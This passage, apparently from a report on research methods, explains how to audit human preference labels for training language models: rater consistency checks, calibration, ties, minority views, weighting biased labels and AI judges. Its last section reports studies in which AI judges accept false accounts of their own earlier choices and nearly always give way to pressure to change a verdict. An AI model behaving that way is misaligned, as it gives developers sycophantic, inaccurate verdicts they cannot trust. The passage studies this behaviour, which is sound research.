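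Ghafouri and colleagues consider 15 to 20 repeats enough to estimate one rater's consistency reliably, which is optimistic. A rater who repeats her choice 75% of the time in the long run could easily repeat it anywhere from 55% to 90% of the time in a sample of 20. With the 100 repeats per rater in their own example, that range would narrow to between about 67% and 83%.

Rewording a question without changing its meaning shows whether raters are reacting to the phrasing. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "helpful" and "assist the user effectively" as equivalent, but not "accurate" and "accurate and complete", because the second adds a requirement. They also accept "harmful" and "dangerous", which is doubtful, since an insult can be harmful without being dangerous. Writing good pairs takes care, but the researchers estimate two to four hours for 1,000 pairs, which allows at most about 14 seconds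 for each.

To check whether wording affects ratings, a developer can show each version to half the raters. This needs no extra labels, but it detects only a shift in the average. Showing both versions to the same rater measures how much the wording affects her choices, but the developer also needs exact repeats for comparison. If raters change 25% of their choices on exact repeats and 35% on reworded ones, the wording can account for only the extra ten percentage points.

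Swapping the two answers' positions detects a preference for one side of the screen. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer looks consistent on exact repeats but changes her choice every time the answers change sides, so it makes sense to swap the answers in half of the repeats. If raters can't choose a tie, showing them two identical answers is an even more direct test, much like the identical stockings in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment. Neither test detects a liking for long or flattering answers, because those features move with the answer.

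Items with known answers test whether raters are paying attention. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that these items should have a nearly certain answer and look like the rest of the task. In their experiments on Prolific, such items revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual survey check of telling people which box to tick. A company can tie a bonus to raters' performance on these items, but each extra item helps less because raters adjust their effort to the test. In the researchers' model, the company's loss from imperfect monitoring shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of these items, so going from 25 items to 100 would cut the loss by a little more than half.

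Known-answer items test only easy comparisons. A rater who spots a wrong figure, such as 108.3 °C, may still reward flattery when both answers are correct. The choice of items can also introduce bias. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to help select theirs, and if such a model gives jargon higher scores, raters could lose a bonus for preferring plain English.

None of these checks catches a rater who consistently applies her own meaning of "helpful". To find such differences, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understand the criteria. People are poor at explaining their own choices, so an interviewer should ask for more than a definition. She could show the rater an informative and a comforting answer to the same worried user, and ask which is more helpful. If raters disagree, the developer needs to specify in the guidelines which kind of help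 it wants.

A steady bias that every rater shares can pass all five checks. A developer can look for it with pairs of answers that differ in one feature, such as length in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest also tracking how labels change within a session, from one date to the next, and after a run of distressing prompts. A sudden jump on the day new guidelines arrive probably comes from the guidelines, while a slow drift within sessions suggests tiredness or strain. A bias present from the first day would show neither pattern.

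### An audit of 400 repeated comparisons

Suppose 20 raters each see 20 of their earlier comparisons again, 400 in all, and reverse their choice in 100 of them. The reversal rate is 25%, with a 95% interval of about 21% to 29%. The interval should be somewhat wider if some raters are much less consistent than others.

To turn this into an error rate, assume that a rater has an underlying preference and that each judgement misses it with probability e, independently of her other judgement. She reverses herself when exactly one of the two is an error:

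reversal rate = 2 × e × (1 − e)

A reversal rate of 0.25 gives an error rate, e, of about 0.146, or nearly 15% of single judgements. The ends of the interval give 12% and 18%.

Two raters with the same underlying preferences and this error rate will agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.854² + 0.146², or 75%, of the time. If they actually agree on only 63% of another 400 comparisons, the shortfall is 12 points, with a margin of error of about six points. Random error is a poor explanation for that gap, and the two raters probably differ in what they want or in how they read the guidelines. On comparisons where their underlying preferences differ, they would agree only when exactly one of them makes an error, which happens 25% of the time. An overall agreement rate of 63% therefore implies that their preferences differ on about 24% of comparisons.

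The 75% depends less on the assumptions than the 15% does. Suppose half the comparisons are so clear that nobody gets them wrong, and the other half are toss-ups. Raters would still reverse 25% of their choices, and two raters would agree 75% of the time, but it would be odd to call any choice on a toss-up an error.

Averages for a whole pool can mislead, however. If half the raters never make a mistake and the other half choose at random, the average reversal rate is again 25%, but two raters picked at random would agree only about 62% of the time, although nobody in the pool holds a different view. A developer should therefore look at each rater's reversals before concluding that the raters hold different views. In this example, the careful raters would reverse none of their 20 choices, and the others would reverse about ten.

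Memory makes raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose they recognise 30% of the repeats and give the same answer as before. All the reversals then come from the other 70%, where the true reversal rate is about 36%. The estimated error rate rises from 15% to 23%, and two raters with identical preferences would agree only 64% of the time, so an observed agreement of 63% would no longer be evidence of a real difference between them.

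After 20 other items, a rater may have forgotten two bland answers, but probably not one that calls mayonnaise a weapon. A developer can repeat some items after an hour and others after a week. If raters reverse their judgements more often after a week, those who saw items again after an hour were probably remembering some of their earlier ratings and repeating them. Raters may also have learned something between the two ratings, as the two raters in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* seem to have done.

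Another option is to have raters compare three answers two at a time, so that no pair repeats. Wu recommends consistency checks of this kind. A rater who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. If they prefer C to A, their choices are circular. Someone choosing at random will make circular choices in a quarter of such sets, compared with about an eighth for someone with a clear ranking and a 15% error rate. The check won't catch a rater who always picks the longest answer, because those choices are never circular.

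Anthropic's researchers also agreed with the original raters of the company's public preference data about 63% of the time. Wu infers from this that 10–15% of judgements are noise. But if the researchers and raters had the same preferences and error rates, about 25% of judgements would have to be errors to produce that level of agreement. Either the labels are noisier than Wu estimates or some of the disagreement reflected different preferences, and it is hard to tell which without repeated items.

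Raters can score consistently and still disagree with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, raters barely changed their scores when they saw the same pair of responses again. But on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement with one another was 0.61 for similarity of form and only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Telling those raters to concentrate harder would probably not have made them agree more.

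### Guidelines and calibration

The results of an audit suggest where to start:

| What the audit finds | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| One rater reverses about half her choices | She is guessing or can't do the task | Talk to her, then exclude her labels if nothing else explains it |
| Many raters reverse the same comparisons | The answers are nearly equal | Offer a tie |
| Choices change with the wording but not on exact repeats | The question steers raters | Rewrite the question |
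| Choices follow one side of the screen | Position bias | Randomise the sides |
| Raters are steady but disagree | They read the guidelines differently or hold different views | Interview them |

Better guidelines are among the easiest remedies, since a few hours' editing affects every later label. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report with advice on working with expert raters, cites an analysis of guidelines from leading language-technology conferences. The analysis found that 77% had at least one of eight recurring faults, such as an ambiguous definition, an unclear scale or no advice on edge cases.

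In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how far instructions can change people's choices. Participants compared routes in a game where a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal. The researchers trained people to choose either by the points collected along the route or by how far each route fell short of the best possible play. People's choices then closely followed the rule they had learned. Changing only the question had a significant effect in some settings but not in others. In a follow-up, people had to apply their training to a new domain and no longer conformed to one of the rules, perhaps because the exercise was too tiring.

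These results concern a game with known scores, so they are weak evidence of how much training would help people rate chatbot answers. But they show that training can teach people a rule whether or not it matches how they would otherwise choose. Such training is useful if the developer wants raters to apply company policy, but it would spoil a study of what the public prefers.

In a calibration session, raters judge the same few items separately and then discuss where they differed. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) had two raters score ten responses on scales from 0 to 3 before the main rating work. They discussed scores that differed by two points or more and agreed on how to handle recurring ambiguities. Nobody graded the round, so neither rater had a reason to hide confusion.

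Agreement after such a session can be misleading. During rater training for *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group conversations about chess puzzles, agreement with the reference labels rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. But raters had seen those labels before revising their own, and the paper warns against treating the second figure as independent agreement. Raters' impressions of how well they agree can also be misleading. In *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026), most students said their group had reached consensus, but average agreement across 23 groups was 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A fairer test is a second round in which raters separately judge items nobody has discussed.

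The cost is mostly paid time. A 90-minute session for 40 raters at $20 an hour costs $1,200, the same as 2,400 labels at $0.50 each. The session may still be worthwhile if it prevents thousands of labels from following the wrong standard, but the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study still disagreed after a session of that length.

New raters need calibration too. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell mainly because of one newcomer, whose agreement with two experienced raters was 0.08 and 0.11, close to chance. The team discussed the disagreements and revised the guidelines. Removing the newcomer would have raised agreement faster, but the team might have missed what was unclear to a first-time reader of the guidelines.

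Ghafouri and colleagues advise collecting a first batch of ratings with the checks built in, fixing the items and instructions that cause trouble, and then rating again. Any reflection exercises and limits on disturbing material should also be in place by then. The researchers estimate that repeats alone add 5–10% to the cost and that repeats with reworded items add 15–25%, although their worked example with reworded items comes to only 7–10%. A full study with interviews would add at least half to the budget.

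### Ties and confidence

When two answers are nearly equal, a forced choice gives small biases more influence. A "no preference" button lets raters avoid it.

Ties take little effort to collect, but the developer then has to decide what to do with them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that voters on Chatbot Arena declared more ties between closely matched models, at a median rate of 21.1%, and that dropping the ties made the evidence for a winner look stronger. Suppose 44 people choose A, 35 choose B and 21 call it a tie. Without the ties, A wins 56% of the votes, a gap of 0.23 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side reduces the gap to 0.18.

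Strong preferences may be steadier than weak ones. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to their own ChatGPT questions, and ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called that answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", but with so few comparisons the difference could be chance.

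The researchers then used only the clear preferences to train and test their model, which left 291 pairs out of 821 judgements. This filter removes the close comparisons, where a reward model has most to learn. Collecting a few more labels on those pairs would keep them in the data.

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) tested labels that also record a rater's hesitation. It reports 17.9% higher agreement than with a simple choice between two answers, but only five raters used each format, so a few unusually careful people could explain the result.

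A rater can feel sure and be wrong, and a confidently worded answer may make her feel more sure. Items with known answers can show whether she is more accurate when she is more confident. If she is right on 95% of the items she marks "very sure" and 60% of those she marks "unsure", the developer has reason to give her confident labels more weight. If she is right on 75% of the items in both groups, her confidence ratings don't help the developer decide how to weight her labels.

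### Discussion among raters

Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also change what raters are willing to say. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), raters checked sentences for prejudice against autistic people. Working alone, half of them labelled certain sentences as ableist but not anti-autistic. As a group, they called those sentences explicitly anti-autistic and stopped using the middle category. They also felt less confident about calling a sentence "not ableist" in front of others, and chose "unrelated" instead.

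The group may have noticed something individuals missed, or raters may have avoided the labels that were hardest to defend. The final labels alone can't show which, so each rater's first label is worth keeping.

Discussion also takes a lot of paid time. If five people spend ten minutes on one comparison, they use 50 minutes of labour, enough for 25 two-minute judgements. Discussion makes most sense for a few difficult cases that will become examples in the guidelines.

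### Keeping disagreement in the data

Developers often remove comparisons or raters that lower agreement. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because raters couldn't agree on which output was better. This may remove careless labels, but it also removes questions on which people hold different views.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) warns that common agreement scores encourage developers to filter out raters who differ from the majority, even when those raters have made no mistakes. Suppose 20 of 100 raters have disabilities and judge 30% of the jokes in a batch differently from the other 80, and nobody makes a mistake. Two raters picked at random agree about 90% of the time. The 20 match the majority on only 70% of the jokes, so a rule that excludes anyone below 75% removes all of them. Agreement then rises to 100%, and the developer might report this as an improvement in quality.

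Coyne lists removing raters who give unexpected answers among the choices developers should justify. If developers want raters to apply company policy, it can be reasonable to remove someone who keeps departing from it. If they want to know what different people think, they should exclude raters who click randomly or fail fair questions with known answers, but not raters who simply hold minority views.

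One alternative is to train a model on the full spread of labels, preserving a 60–40 split between raters. Another is jury learning, in which a developer chooses the make-up of an imaginary jury and a model predicts how its members would judge. A chatbot still has to give one answer, but the developer then has to decide openly whose judgement prevails.

Distinguishing a minority view from careless work requires enough labels from the minority. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical method for separating the two. In simulations, the method needed more labels per item as the group got smaller, partly because random assignment leaves many items without a label from a small group. If a group makes up 10% of the raters and three random raters judge each item, 73% of items will have no label from the group. With 15 raters per item, that falls to 21%, but the labels cost five times as much. Deliberately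 assigning group members to relevant items would be cheaper.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups considered unsafe some content that the majority had called safe. It proposes adding the smaller groups' objections to the majority's, so that a filter flags content if any group would. This protects people whose concerns would be lost in a majority vote, but it can only make the filter stricter. Some raters are more likely to call African American English toxic, so adding every group's objections could silence its speakers.

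### Giving less weight to suspect labels

Horter and colleagues' method, which gives less weight to labels that look biased, helped at every mix of correct and tempting labels in the table. The figures show the percentage of the model's answers that were correct after training, compared with 42.4% before.

| Correct labels : tempting labels | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
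| 1 : 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 : 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The weighted model did about as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a separate test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, so weighted training doesn't seem to have harmed its general truthfulness. A second model, from the Qwen family, improved from 45.8% to 60.0% after weighted training.

The method's success depends heavily on how well the judge detects bias. Overall, the judge identified the more biased answer 82.2% of the time. For kinds of bias the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, weighting raised the share of correct answers by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four kinds it recognised less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one percentage point.

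The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the biases that the judge consistently got backwards, and reversed its verdicts on those. This worked because they knew which bias each question was designed to trigger. A developer with a million ordinary comparisons wouldn't have that information, and would also have to pay for the judge to read every pair.

Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI decides that people didn't mean what they chose. They defend the method for errors that psychologists have studied for decades, such as ignoring how common a disease is when interpreting a test. That defence doesn't apply to matters of taste, such as a rater's preference for the looser of two goldfish poems, because there is no correct answer.

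### Replacing raters with AI judges

An AI judge doesn't get tired or need counselling, but it can accept a false account of its own choices. Wu gave fifteen models 200 pairs of answers and asked each model to choose one answer from each pair and explain why. Wu then sent a message congratulating the model on preferring the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected this false account, accepting it at most 1.5% of the time. The other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

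Some models seem to have caught the mistake by rereading their own explanation. When Wu had them choose without giving reasons, four accepted the false account significantly more often. The rate for one, DeepSeek-R1, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

Wu also tested how models responded to pressure, using a message that described the model's choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Among the thirteen models for which this test ran properly, the median rate of giving way was 91.4%. Even models that had reliably corrected the false account of their choice usually gave way.

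This matters more in systems where several models debate or a person can question the verdict than in those where the developer records a judge's single choice at once, which leaves no chance to argue. Many of the pairs were also close, and changing a verdict on a close pair isn't necessarily a fault. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and newer models may behave differently.

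AI judges may also rate answers differently from the people they replace. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared answers that used personal information about the user with answers that didn't. An AI judge matched the users' choices only 59.6% of the time, and AI judges and reward models favoured the personalised answers substantially more often than users did.

Combining people and AI may work better than either alone. The developers of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) had different combinations label the same comparisons again and measured how often they matched the original human-verified labels:

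| Who labelled the comparisons | Objective tasks | Subjective tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI guided by people | 87% | 77% |
| AI guided by people, with relevant earlier examples | 93% | 84% |

Human guidance helped the AI on both kinds of task. But on subjective tasks, AI guided by people did only one point better than people alone until it also had relevant earlier examples.

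A developer can audit an AI judge much as she would a human rater, but repeating identical comparisons reveals little. Wu set the judges to give their most likely reply, and a judge with that setting will usually repeat its choice, even a poor one. The developer can learn more by swapping the positions of the answers, rewording the questions, and checking the judge against a sample of comparisons that people have judged without seeing its verdict.
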